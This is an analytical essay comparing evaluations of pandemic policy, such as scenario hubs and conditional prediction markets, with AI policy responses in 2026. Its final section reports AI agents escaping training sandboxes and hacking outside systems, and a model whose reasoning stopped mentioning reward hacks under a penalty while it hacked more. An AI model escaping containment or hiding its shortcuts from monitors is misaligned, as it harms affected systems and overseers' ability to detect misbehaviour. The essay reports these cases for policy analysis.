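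The procedure was better than that of most pandemic surveys. After a first set of projections, the groups discussed them without knowing whose was whose, then revised their own. The discussion revealed that they had counted "days closed" from different starting dates, and that one trigger for reopening, a fall to 1% of the peak, was so strict that several models never reached it. The organisers fixed both problems before the second set. Nobody had clarified the word "loosened" in this way before the Georgia survey. The procedure was slow, however, and the groups submitted their final projections on 12 July for a decision dated 15 May.

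The ranking, however, was almost inevitable. The four strategies differ mainly in how long workplaces stay shut. In any model where people infect each other at work, longer closure means fewer infections, so the models had to put "closed" first and "open" last whatever they assumed about the virus. The agreement shows that all the groups thought closures reduce infections, but not that closures do more good than harm. To judge that, the county needs estimates of how many infections each strategy would lead to. By the medians, reopening at 5% of the peak instead of staying closed allows 55 more working days or weekends of open business and leads to about 7,800 more infections, or roughly 140 for each day. A group whose model gave a quarter of that number might rank the four strategies in the same order but recommend a different one.

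Shea and colleagues compared one strategy with real data, using 84 counties of similar size that kept a full or partial stay-at-home order until November 2020. The median county reported 48 deaths, compared with a projected median of 73. Half of the counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, compared with a projected 12 to 228. This is a fair check on the totals, but the projected interval is so wide that the check was easy to pass. It doesn't test the ranking of strategies, because it covers only the closed strategy, in counties that chose to stay closed.

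### When models agree because they share an assumption

Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024) studied agreement more generally in *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?* They simulated 2,091 versions of a simple epidemic model, each with its own rates of transmission and recovery, in a population of 1,000. In each version, they compared doing nothing, cutting transmission by 30%, and vaccinating about 1% of susceptible people a day. Cutting transmission tended to work best when recovery was quick, and vaccination when it was slow.

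In a random draw of six models, there was a 68% chance that at least four agreed on which of the two measures was better, and an 18% chance that four agreed on the size of the uncontrolled epidemic to within 20 infections. The comparison overstates the case for using models to rank measures, because chance alone would produce about as much agreement when there are only two options. Six coin tosses split three against three 31% of the time, so at least four match in the other 69%.

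Their other statistic, Kendall's W, runs from 0 for no agreement on ranks to 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.8 when the options included doing nothing, but only 0.19 when they compared just the two actual interventions. Models that ranked at random would average one divided by the number of models, or 0.17 for a set of six. So nearly all the apparent agreement came from every model ranking doing nothing last.

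The models disagreed mostly where the choice between the two measures made little difference. Among models with a basic reproduction number between 3 and 4, the better measure differed in 45% of pairs, but the gap between the two measures was never more than 44 infections per 1,000 people. In the other models, the gap was as large as 250.

Wade-Malone and colleagues also examined the real hub, using 728 sets of projections for states and the country. Differences between models accounted for about 72% of the variation in projected hospital admissions, and differences between scenarios for only 23%. More than half of the models agreed on a scenario's rank in over 90% of cases. At least three quarters agreed about 70% of the time for the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios, but only about a third of the time for the two in the middle. The models agreed on ranks more than the spread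 in their projected totals would suggest, especially in the early rounds, when everyone knew in advance that more vaccination was better.

All the simulated models also used the same figures for how well the measures worked. Wade-Malone and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about this may affect rankings more than uncertainty about the virus. For example, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* ran 37 Ebola models and found that reducing transmission in the community generally worked best if all measures were equally effective. But if health workers could achieve only 20% effectiveness in the community and 40% at funerals, reducing transmission at funerals worked better.

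Models can agree and all be wrong if they share a false assumption. Suppose three models disagree about R but all assume that measure A cuts it by 30% and measure B by 20%. The table gives the share of the population that eventually catches the virus in a simple epidemic with no other changes in behaviour. The last column shows the result if measure A actually cuts R by only 7%, perhaps because frightened people have already given up most of what it forbids.

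| R without measures | Measure A, as assumed | Measure B | Measure A, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% | 31% | 51% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 80% | 87% |
| 3.0 | 82% | 88% | 92% |

The three models' totals for measure A range from 9% to 82%, and all three rank it above B. That ranking is wrong, and adding more models with the same assumption would not correct it. The models' agreement is evidence that the choice between A and B doesn't depend on R, but not evidence about the assumed 30%, which was not tested.

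The groups in Shea and colleagues' study were less exposed to this because they chose their own figures for how well closures worked. The organisers also looked for any factor that would reverse the choice and found none, but their search covered only possibilities that at least one group had modelled. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a simulation study of ways to combine models, likewise assumed that the truth lay within the models' range, though it acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice.

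*Comparison of two simulators for individual based models in HIV epidemiology* compared eight models of HIV in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Two of them gave similar projections of the epidemic without an intervention but different projections of the intervention's effect. Fitting both models to past data could not show which was right.

A hub could expose a shared assumption by making it one axis of the 2×2 table. That axis would be how much the order changes behaviour, say 7% or 30%, and the other would be whether the order is imposed. Each team would report the order's effect under both figures, so officials could see whether their decision depends on this poorly measured number.

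## Conditional prediction markets

In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on an outcome, such as deaths next month, and the market refunds every bet unless a stated condition holds, such as a lockdown. The policy is left to whoever decides it, whereas in a scenario projection the modeller sets it. Supporters hope the prices will show what each option would lead to, because traders lose money when they are wrong. Critics reply that the prices are only conditional forecasts, with the same bias as any others.

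### Two prices and a decision

Suppose two traders bet on whether a state will have more than 1,000 deaths next month if it locks down. One stakes $3 on yes and the other $7 on no. If the state locks down, the winner takes the $10. If it doesn't, both get their stakes back, so the trader who bets on yes only has to consider the cases where the state locks down. She breaks even on average if deaths exceed 1,000 in 30% of those cases.

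In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Robin Hanson builds the same bet out of simpler contracts. A dealer sells a set of four for one dollar. Each pays a dollar in one case: lockdown and many deaths, lockdown and few deaths, no lockdown and many deaths, or no lockdown and few deaths. Exactly one will pay, so the dealer takes no risk. Traders then buy and sell the contracts among themselves. If "lockdown and many deaths" trades at 12 cents and the two lockdown contracts together at 40, the implied chance of many deaths given a lockdown is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%. If the corresponding prices without a lockdown are 9 and 60 cents, the implied chance of many deaths without one is 15%.

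Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1999 that organisations compare two such prices and choose the option with the better price. He later used the name "futarchy" for a form of government that works this way, in which voters choose the goal and the government adopts the policy that traders expect to serve it best. With the prices above, the government would not lock down.

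In the earlier example of severe and mild outbreaks, a conditional market would price deaths at 460 with a lockdown and 280 without one, so a government that followed the prices would reject a measure that saves 300 lives on average. Hanson calls this distortion *decision selection bias*.

### What forecasters offered on COVID-19

Most of the paid forecasting in 2020 and 2021 predicted what would happen without conditioning on government policy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned regularly updated forecasts from Good Judgment's superforecasters (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*). It also recommended two contracts with the forecasting company Hypermind for forecasts of the pandemic's trajectory, one for $72,000 (Open Philanthropy) and one for $311,333 (Good Ventures, *Hypermind — COVID-19 Forecasting*, 2021). The questions on reopening dates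 from Metaculus and Good Judgment were also unconditional. It is unclear whether any real-money market in those years priced cases or deaths conditional on a lockdown or a reopening.

Apart from its question about Georgia without the reopening, Metaculus did carry one pair of forecasts conditional on an intervention. It came from Ought, a research organisation, whose amanda@ought, in *Possible Worlds Series*, announced several paired questions. Two of them were about American COVID-19 deaths in 2021, depending on whether anyone ran a human challenge trial before 5 February of that year. In such a trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. Metaculus' *If at least one human challenge trial is run for COVID-19* (2020) and Metaculus' *If no human challenge trials are run for COVID-19* (2020) give the results:

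| Condition | Forecasters | Median deaths in 2021 | Middle half of the forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 49 | 411,000 | 300,000–529,000 | Ambiguous |
| No trial | 50 | 460,000 | 352,000–574,000 | 460,400 |

Nobody ran a trial in time, so only the "no trial" forecast could be scored, and its median was almost exactly right. The gap of 49,000 deaths between the two forecasts is harder to interpret. Forecasters may have thought that a trial would speed up vaccination, or that a country willing to run one would also be quicker in other ways. They also had little reason to update the "trial" forecast as a trial became less likely, because that forecast would probably never be scored.

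The median was probably accurate partly by luck. Another Metaculus question was about total American deaths by the end of 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday*, forecasts on it began at about 500,000 and averaged almost 690,000 by around the start of February 2021, when 440,000 people had died. About 337,000 people had died by the end of 2020, so the later average implies some 353,000 deaths in 2021. Two Metaculus forecasts of nearly the same quantity therefore differed by more than 100,000 deaths, twice the gap between the trial and no-trial forecasts.

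### Hypermind's forecasts of a Trump win or loss

In the closest case with paid forecasters, Open Philanthropy commissioned Hypermind's forecasters to predict five American indicators, including COVID-19 deaths, if Donald Trump won the 2020 election and if he didn't. They made their forecasts between August and November 2020. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, written by a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, compares the forecasts with the data for 2022.

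The forecasters expected 100,000 to 300,000 deaths, and the outcome was 750,000. The post calls this "total COVID deaths", but the figure would fit deaths in 2021 and 2022 together, with 460,400 in 2021 according to Metaculus and about 290,000 in 2022. It can't be a count from the start of the pandemic, because the country had already passed 200,000 deaths in September 2020, and the 337,000 deaths in 2020 bring the total to nearly 800,000 by the end of 2021.

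The forecast got the worst possible score, minus infinity, because it was graded with a log score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, and the forecasters had given that answer none. The entry form may be part of the reason. The error was about 13 times the gap between the two conditions, which implies a gap of 35,000 to 50,000 deaths, with more under Trump. The gap was also 8.8% of the range of answers Hypermind allowed, so that range was only about 400,000 to 570,000 deaths wide. The true answer was probably above the top of the range, where no forecaster could have entered it.

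The two conditions produced similar forecasts for all five indicators. Each indicator had a pair of forecasts for 2022 and another for 2024, and only one of these ten pairs, COVID-19 deaths by 2024, differed by more than 10% of the allowed range. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* suggests that a gap smaller than the forecasters' usual error is more likely to be noise than signal.

The warning is sensible, but large errors in the forecasts don't by themselves make the gap between them wrong. Suppose the forecasts were 200,000 deaths under one president and 240,000 under the other, and everyone missed a variant that killed 550,000 more people whoever was in office. Both forecasts would be far too low, but the gap of 40,000 would be exactly right. If the president's policies instead changed deaths by a fifth, the true gap in an epidemic with 750,000 deaths would be about 150,000, and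 the forecast gap would be far too small. We can't tell from the data which is the case, because Trump lost and nobody observed what would have happened if he had won.

The gap also doesn't measure the effect of any single policy, because a president brings a whole set of policies and the news that changes votes may also be news about the epidemic. The same caution applies to *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, a crowd forecast from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Despite its title, it compares two forecasts, each conditional on a different candidate winning.

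### Why a price is not an effect

The objection holds even if traders are sensible and well informed. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes a hypothetical market on whether North Korea would attack an American city if Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush became president. In the example, the world is in one of seven equally likely states. Kim Jong Un stays in power in four of them, and he attacks in two of those four, whoever is president, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate.

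But Clinton wins in three of the states and Bush in four, and each group includes one state with an attack. The price of an attack is therefore 1/3 given a Clinton win and 1/4 given a Bush win. Every trader knows that the president makes no difference to the chance of an attack, yet anyone who bets at 2/7 loses money. Anders_H explained to a commenter that this happens only if the event that affects both the vote and the attack comes after the trade and before the vote.

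The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made the general argument in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) and sharpened it in "Futarchy's fundamental flaw" (June 2025). Even a conditional market that estimates P(Y | X) perfectly doesn't necessarily estimate P(Y | do(X)), which decisions need. The two differ whenever the decision reveals something that matters for the outcome. In 2022, a market using internet points gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought most of the gap was probably due to the danger of the zone itself. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, so the gap in prices reflected both effects.

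A partial fix is to bet on an outcome well after the decision, for example deaths in May given a lockdown in the first week of April. May's deaths can't cause that lockdown, but both could still have a common cause, such as a severe outbreak in March that the government can see and the traders can't.

Anders_H thought that an absolute commitment to follow the market would solve the problem in theory. If only the price determines the decision, a minister's private information can't affect it. Dynomight disagrees, because the price itself carries information. Suppose a bent coin has either a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, equally likely, so a trader's best guess is 40%. If someone measures the coin and refunds all bets unless the chance of heads is above 50%, a contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 60 cents, because it only counts when the coin is the 60% one. A market that cancels bets when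 the price ends below 50 cents works like a less accurate version of that measurement. Each trader should therefore bid somewhat above 40 cents, because the others may know more than she does.

Dynomight proved that no payout rule can fix this if the market must refund bets whenever the price ends below some threshold. Suppose two traders both think the bet has a 50% chance of going ahead, and that the coin then has a 70% chance of heads. If the market cancels the bet, one thinks the coin would have had a 10% chance of heads and the other thinks 50%. Their overall estimates of the chance of heads are therefore 40% and 60%. They expect the same return under any payout rule, because they disagree only about cases in which both get a refund. They will pay the same price, so nobody can tell from the price which of them is right.

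The proof is sound, but it covers only markets that always refund in the same circumstances. It shows that prices can't recover everyone's beliefs, which doesn't mean that the best option will usually have the worse price. A commenter on the post argued that the distortion is greatest for options unlikely to be chosen, since traders can buy them cheaply and will probably get a refund. Overpaying becomes risky as the price approaches the level at which the option is chosen. On this view, the market could still lead to good choices even if the prices of rejected options are misleading.

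### The coin market of 2025

Dynomight had constructed a case where the worse option does get the higher price. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, they will bid it up and the bet will pay off. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will bid it down and everyone who bet on it will get a refund.

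Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, then ran this as a real market and promised to reveal coin B's true nature 24 hours before trading closed. Coin B rose to about 90%, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, even though everyone knew its chance of heads was 59%. The price was reasonable for this bet, because the contract would be worth 90 cents if traders expected the market to flip the wrong coin about 14% of the time.

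Bailey's market would still have led to flipping the better coin, because once traders knew what coin B was, its price would go to nearly a dollar or nearly zero. Only the earlier prices were misleading. Dynomight accepted this and proposed a version in which the decision could come at any moment. Every day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number changes nothing.

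In that version the market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal. If coin B is trading higher, the market flips it every time it closes early and 59% of the time it closes late, or 79.5% of the time overall. Coin B is flipped and lands heads in 59% of all cases, so the contract is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or 74 cents. Even if coin B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its contract would be worth 62 cents and the market would still choose it. Whenever the market closed early, it would then flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

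The Manifold newsletter calls this an edge case and compares it to gerrymandering, which people don't usually see as a reason to abandon elections. The case requires that traders know the odds precisely, that they learn the truth before the market closes, and that a single market makes the decision. In an epidemic, though, new information is certain to arrive before the decision, because case counts come out every day. The outbreak example shows that the bias can arise even when traders don't know the exact odds and no market makes the decision.

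The newsletter also describes a test that went well for futarchy. Manifold's users played best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors against another user, Tumbles, choosing each move by conditional market. They won 4–3, though random play would win such a match half the time.

### Hanson's remedies, tried on a lockdown

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give biased prices. In his 2025 reply, "Futarchy's Minor Flaw", he argued that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone decides on the basis of that information. He thinks organisations can avoid this sequence and that the problem is rare. In "Decision Selection Bias", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he constructs a market that wrongly favours keeping a chief executive whom the company should fire, then shows that most other patterns of uncertainty do not make the market favour the wrong choice.

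The question for pandemic policy is whether a lockdown decision can avoid the sequence. Here are his remedies, applied to the outbreak example.

Hanson wrote in 2006 that people with access to the decision-makers' information should be able to bet. If officials know the outbreak is severe and trade on it, the prices become 500 deaths with a lockdown and 1,000 without, and the market correctly favours locking down. But this works only if nearly all of their information reaches the price. If traders learn the severity with 80% accuracy, the market wrongly favours no lockdown even in outbreaks that look severe, with prices of 489 deaths with a lockdown and 446 without. With 95% accuracy, it correctly favours a lockdown in outbreaks that look severe (498 deaths with a lockdown, 743 without) but wrongly favours no lockdown in those that look mild (229 with, 205 without). Officials would also make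 money by predicting deaths that their own advice affects, which few governments would allow.

Announcing when the decision will come lets traders be confident that no later news will influence it. Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it begins. This addresses case counts published between the trade and the decision, but not what the government already knows privately. Waiting for the announced date also gives infections time to grow, by 26% a day when they double every three days.

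If the market prices determine the decision, the government's private information no longer affects it. The remaining problem is information that reaches traders before trading ends. In response to Dynomight's random closing date, Hanson proposes a separate market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. This suits an epidemic rather well. Each evening, traders could price deaths if the government locks down tonight and deaths if it decides again tomorrow, and the prices would bear directly on the effect of a week's delay on deaths.

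A government would have to commit to a single measure of success, as Anders_H pointed out. If the measure is deaths, the market will favour any lockdown that saves one life, however much schooling or income is lost. With a broader measure of welfare, the government would have to decide before the epidemic began how much a school term is worth relative to a life. Interested parties could also try to move the price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* makes this argument about cryptocurrency projects, where someone proposing a change can push up the price conditional on approval without making the project more valuable. It concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals, which would return part of the decision to people.

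*Deciding a few cases at random* works by design. Hanson proposes rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to choose the policy. Dynomight proposes rolling a 20-sided die, refunding everyone on 19 of the sides and flipping a coin to choose the policy on the other. Traders in the outbreak example would then price deaths at the true averages, 300 and 600.

Hanson notes that randomly adopting a policy is much more expensive than randomly rejecting one, so he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved. He expects this to correct the price for not adopting a policy. A reader asked whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random rejections, and the outbreak example suggests that they would. Randomly cancelling 5% of lockdowns raises average deaths without a lockdown only from 280 to 310, still well below the 460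 with one. In just the outbreaks where a lockdown was randomly cancelled, deaths average 920. Comparing this with 460 gives the correct effect for the outbreaks in which the government would want a lockdown.

It would also cause an average of 460 more deaths each time the die cancelled a lockdown. It is hard to imagine a minister defending those deaths as necessary to get better information for future decisions. Randomization is better suited to policies that are easy to reverse or whose benefits are in real doubt.

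Random decisions also weaken the incentive to trade. With Dynomight's die, a contract on lockdown counts only one time in 40 and is otherwise refunded. A trader who buys a 50-cent contract worth 60 cents therefore expects to make a quarter of a cent, or 0.5% of her stake. At 4% interest a savings account pays as much in six or seven weeks, so the bet is worthwhile only if the refund comes quickly, as it would for a lockdown decision. But a group that wants bars to stay open could distort the price at little risk, since it would also lose money only one time in 40.

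Dynomight lists an easier substitute, which Hanson had proposed for elections, where bets count only if the result is so close that chance nearly decides it. For a lockdown, bets would count only if a court or legislature split by a single vote. Another option is to run a separate pair of markets for each level of a suspected common cause, such as severe and mild outbreaks. Anders_H objects that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of causes. Four causes with two levels each would need 32 markets, and the organisers would have to refund almost every bet.

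In the comments on Dynomight's 2025 post, Hanson also offered a different defence, writing that prices will converge on whichever conditional estimate wins bets and that decisions should use that estimate. In the outbreak example, a government that did so would abandon a measure that halves deaths. Hanson's remedies are more convincing, because they try to make the estimate that wins bets the same as the one that is useful for decisions.

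### A proposal from January 2026

By January 2026, prediction markets had grown to billions of dollars in monthly volume, and Scott Alexander complained that most of the money was going into sports and trivia. In *Mantic Monday*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he suggested a way to remove the bias without randomisation. Each conditional market would be paired with a second market that predicts the conditional market's price on the day before the decision.

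In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans. With or without oil, the Democrats' policies would add 3 percentage points more to GDP than the Republicans'. Ordinary conditional markets show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points, because a Republican win is evidence of oil. By election eve everyone knows whether there is oil, so the conditional prices then differ by the full 3 points. A market that predicts those final prices weights the two cases by their real chances, 25% and 75%, so it also gives 3 points. Hanson added a link to the proposal to his own post on 30 January.

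The same calculation corrects for severity in the outbreak example. If everyone will know the severity by the eve of the decision, secondary markets would give the correct averages, 300 and 600 deaths. Users had already tried derivative markets on the two Manifold coins, and the newsletter reported that the main prices stayed far apart. That doesn't count against Alexander's idea, because the main price is supposed to stay biased and the secondary market's price is the useful one.

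Alexander acknowledges that the method fails if something that affects both the decision and the outcome is still hidden from traders on the eve of the decision. For a lockdown, that includes whatever the government knows from unpublished hospital reports. The method also has difficulty when the decision is nearly certain. Just before a lockdown that everyone expects, hardly anyone will bet on deaths without one, because they will almost certainly get their money back. The price that traders in the secondary market are trying to predict would then mean very little.

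## Where fast AI policy responses resemble pandemic measures and where they differ

Forecasters could also run surveys, scenario models and conditional markets on AI measures. The pandemic's lessons would apply only to the extent that AI measures start, spread and appear in the data as lockdowns did. Four cases that became public in autumn 2026 can be compared with pandemic measures: a training pause at OpenAI, a California ban on driverless cars on freeways, a surge in recorded software flaws, and a penalty in one of Google's training runs.

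### A pause after an escape

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training on web-search tasks got onto the live internet. The agent was meant to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain-name filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tried further attacks on the system. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

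Like most lockdowns, the pause began because something had gone wrong, which biases a comparison of incident counts before and after it. Suppose escapes like this happen at random, once every ten weeks on average, and the pause doesn't make them rarer. The four weeks ending on the day of the escape contain an average of 1.4 escapes: the one that prompted the pause and 0.4 others. The four weeks after training resumes contain an average of 0.4. The comparison would show a 71% fall, due entirely to the pause's timing.

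Counting incidents during the pause is no better, because models can't escape during training while training is stopped. If one escape happened every ten weeks on average, an 11-day pause would prevent about 0.16 escapes on average.

Better monitoring distorts the count in the other direction. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the company using that time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Suppose monitors caught 30% of escapes before a pause and 90% afterwards, while repairs made during the pause cut the true number from 10 to 5. The recorded number would rise from 3 to 4.5. Recorded COVID-19 cases rose in the same way in 2020 when health systems tested more people.

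The decision partly followed a rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that new monitoring tools were to alert OpenAI's staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the run. Stopping the affected run in September fit that procedure. Pausing everything else went further, and an outsider forecasting OpenAI's response on 19 September would have had little reason to expect it.

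OpenAI had also written a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. According to OpenAI, the argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Like a scenario projection, a safety case is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the one about internet access turned out to be false.

A training pause differs from a lockdown once it ends. A lockdown leaves fewer people infected, so the epidemic restarts from a lower level. A training pause has no such benefit, and the risk after training resumes depends on the models and on whatever OpenAI repaired in the meantime. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, has its strongest models continually test the containment. It could have made at least some of these changes while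 other runs continued, so the effect of the pause depends on whether OpenAI would otherwise have made the same repairs, made them later or not made them at all.

### One state's ban and a pause everywhere

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo stressed that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

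Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Only the last three could have served as a comparison for how the cars would have performed on freeways without the ban. The press reported the ban and the nationwide pause on 17 November, so the comparison lasted about six days.

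Suppose Waymo's cars had been entering closed lanes three times a month in California and twice a month elsewhere. After the pause, both numbers are zero. The usual method subtracts the change elsewhere (−2) from the change in California (−3), which gives an estimate that the ban prevented one incident a month. The ban actually prevented five a month if Waymo stopped elsewhere only because of it, and none if Waymo would have stopped everywhere without it.

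The evidence about Waymo's reasons for the wider pause is mixed. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026, which suggests that the company might have stopped without being forced to. But the DMV said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions, so Waymo's own precautions had not been enough. Waymo said it paused more widely to evaluate its performance, but it may also have wanted to avoid similar orders in Arizona, Florida and Texas. Regulators in other states would also have read that the DMV banned the cars because of an "imminent hazard", as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

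This is a more extreme form of the voluntary response that complicated the study of lockdowns. Goolsbee and Syverson could separate the effect of fear from the effect of lockdown orders because businesses on both sides of state lines made their own decisions. Here one company decided for every state, so comparing states cannot separate the effect of a policy from the voluntary response.

In one way the ban is easier to study than a lockdown. Nobody knew exactly how many people obeyed a stay-at-home order, whereas Waymo's freeway rides stopped completely and the company knows how many there had been. The effect on injuries is less clear, because it depends on how dangerous the replacement trips are, and some passengers will have traveled on city streets or with human drivers instead. Restaurant restrictions similarly increased visits to food shops in 2020.

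### Finding more flaws

Security researchers record publicly reported software flaws in a shared catalogue, where each flaw gets a CVE number. In November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000. According to *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 on 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

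More searching finds more flaws in the same software, just as more testing finds more infections in the same population. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4%, but a steady share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. By CVE.ICU's totals, 1.4% is about 670 flaws for 2025 and 1,370 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. If AI had found only flaws that attackers ignore, the share would have halved as the total doubled.

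Other sources also show a rise in exploitation, though a smaller one. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security unit. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) has its own list.

| Source | Evidence of exploitation | Rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|
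| KIberblick, from VulnCheck | 1.4% of published flaws in both years | about 130% |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | 127 flaws in all of 2025, 141 in January–August 2026 | 67% |
| Hinton, from Talos | Additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks | 37% |

An average can also stay steady while two groups change in opposite directions. VulnCheck estimated in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws found with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). If AI found half of the year's flaws, an overall rate of 1.4% means that attackers exploited 1.8% of the other half. The 1% may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Deaths looked reassuringly low in March 2020 because of the same kind of lag. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the totals down by the organisation that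 reported each flaw, which helps to show where the extra searching is happening.

Forecasters also disagree about how the count would change without new policy. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Google's analysts expect AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. If a government introduces a patching rule this winter and the count flattens, the rule will look useless compared with Talos's forecast and effective compared with Google's. Evaluations of lockdowns had the same weakness, since few justified the trend they assumed.

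Testing for a virus and searching for software flaws have different consequences. A person who tests positive can isolate, which reduces the danger. Publishing a flaw lets the software's owner repair it but also shows attackers where to look. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws they fix, which works against anyone who has not yet installed the patches. Suppose a government restricted the models that are best at finding flaws, and the monthly count of published flaws fell by half. The restriction could look like a success even though the software would contain as many flaws as before, fewer people would be repairing them, and attackers with their own tools could still find them.

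### A penalty on what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, where a model scores well in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

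According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 112 to 459, and openly discussed ones would fall from 888 to 801. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would report a 61% improvement, and one who counted openly discussed hacks would report a 10% improvement, even though the model was hacking 26% more often.

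Google compared this with a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in vocabulary. The 26% rise is harder to attribute to the penalty, because models often learn to hack more as training continues.

Germany's stricter testing criteria of November 2020 also changed an indicator without changing the behaviour behind it, but they did not make the virus better at evading tests. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever escapes the penalty, so the indicator can become steadily less reliable for as long as the penalty applies. A regulation that punished developers for hacking that their models openly discussed could have the same effect across the industry, because the easiest way to comply would be to train models not to mention it.

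A developer can train a model twice, changing one thing, and measure the effect directly, with no confounding by indication. Pandemic researchers had no such comparison run, because no country could go through March 2020 twice, once with schools open and once with schools closed. However, the comparison run here was small and not part of any production model, and a much larger model might respond differently. The Oslo gym trial had a similar limitation.

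### No daily count and no R

Pandemic forecasters had daily case and death counts and a theory that connected them to policy. Given an estimate of how much a school closure cut R, they could work out whether cases would then grow or shrink. AI risk has no number like R, so forecasters have no threshold below which a problem shrinks by itself, and they can't multiply the effects of several measures to see whether together they are enough.

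Counts of AI incidents are a poor substitute for counts of deaths, because deaths are all the same kind of event and AI incidents are not. In August 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from Rep. Lieu's office, described security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Meta's case, a testing company's wrongly configured system let the model get onto the internet, where it hacked someone else's system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how its models, with safeguards reduced for a cybersecurity test, broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A list of incidents would count the Hugging Face breach as one and the September visit to a chatbot as another, so the total means very little.

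Some properties of a model go unmeasured because nobody has built a test for them yet. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for it did not exist.

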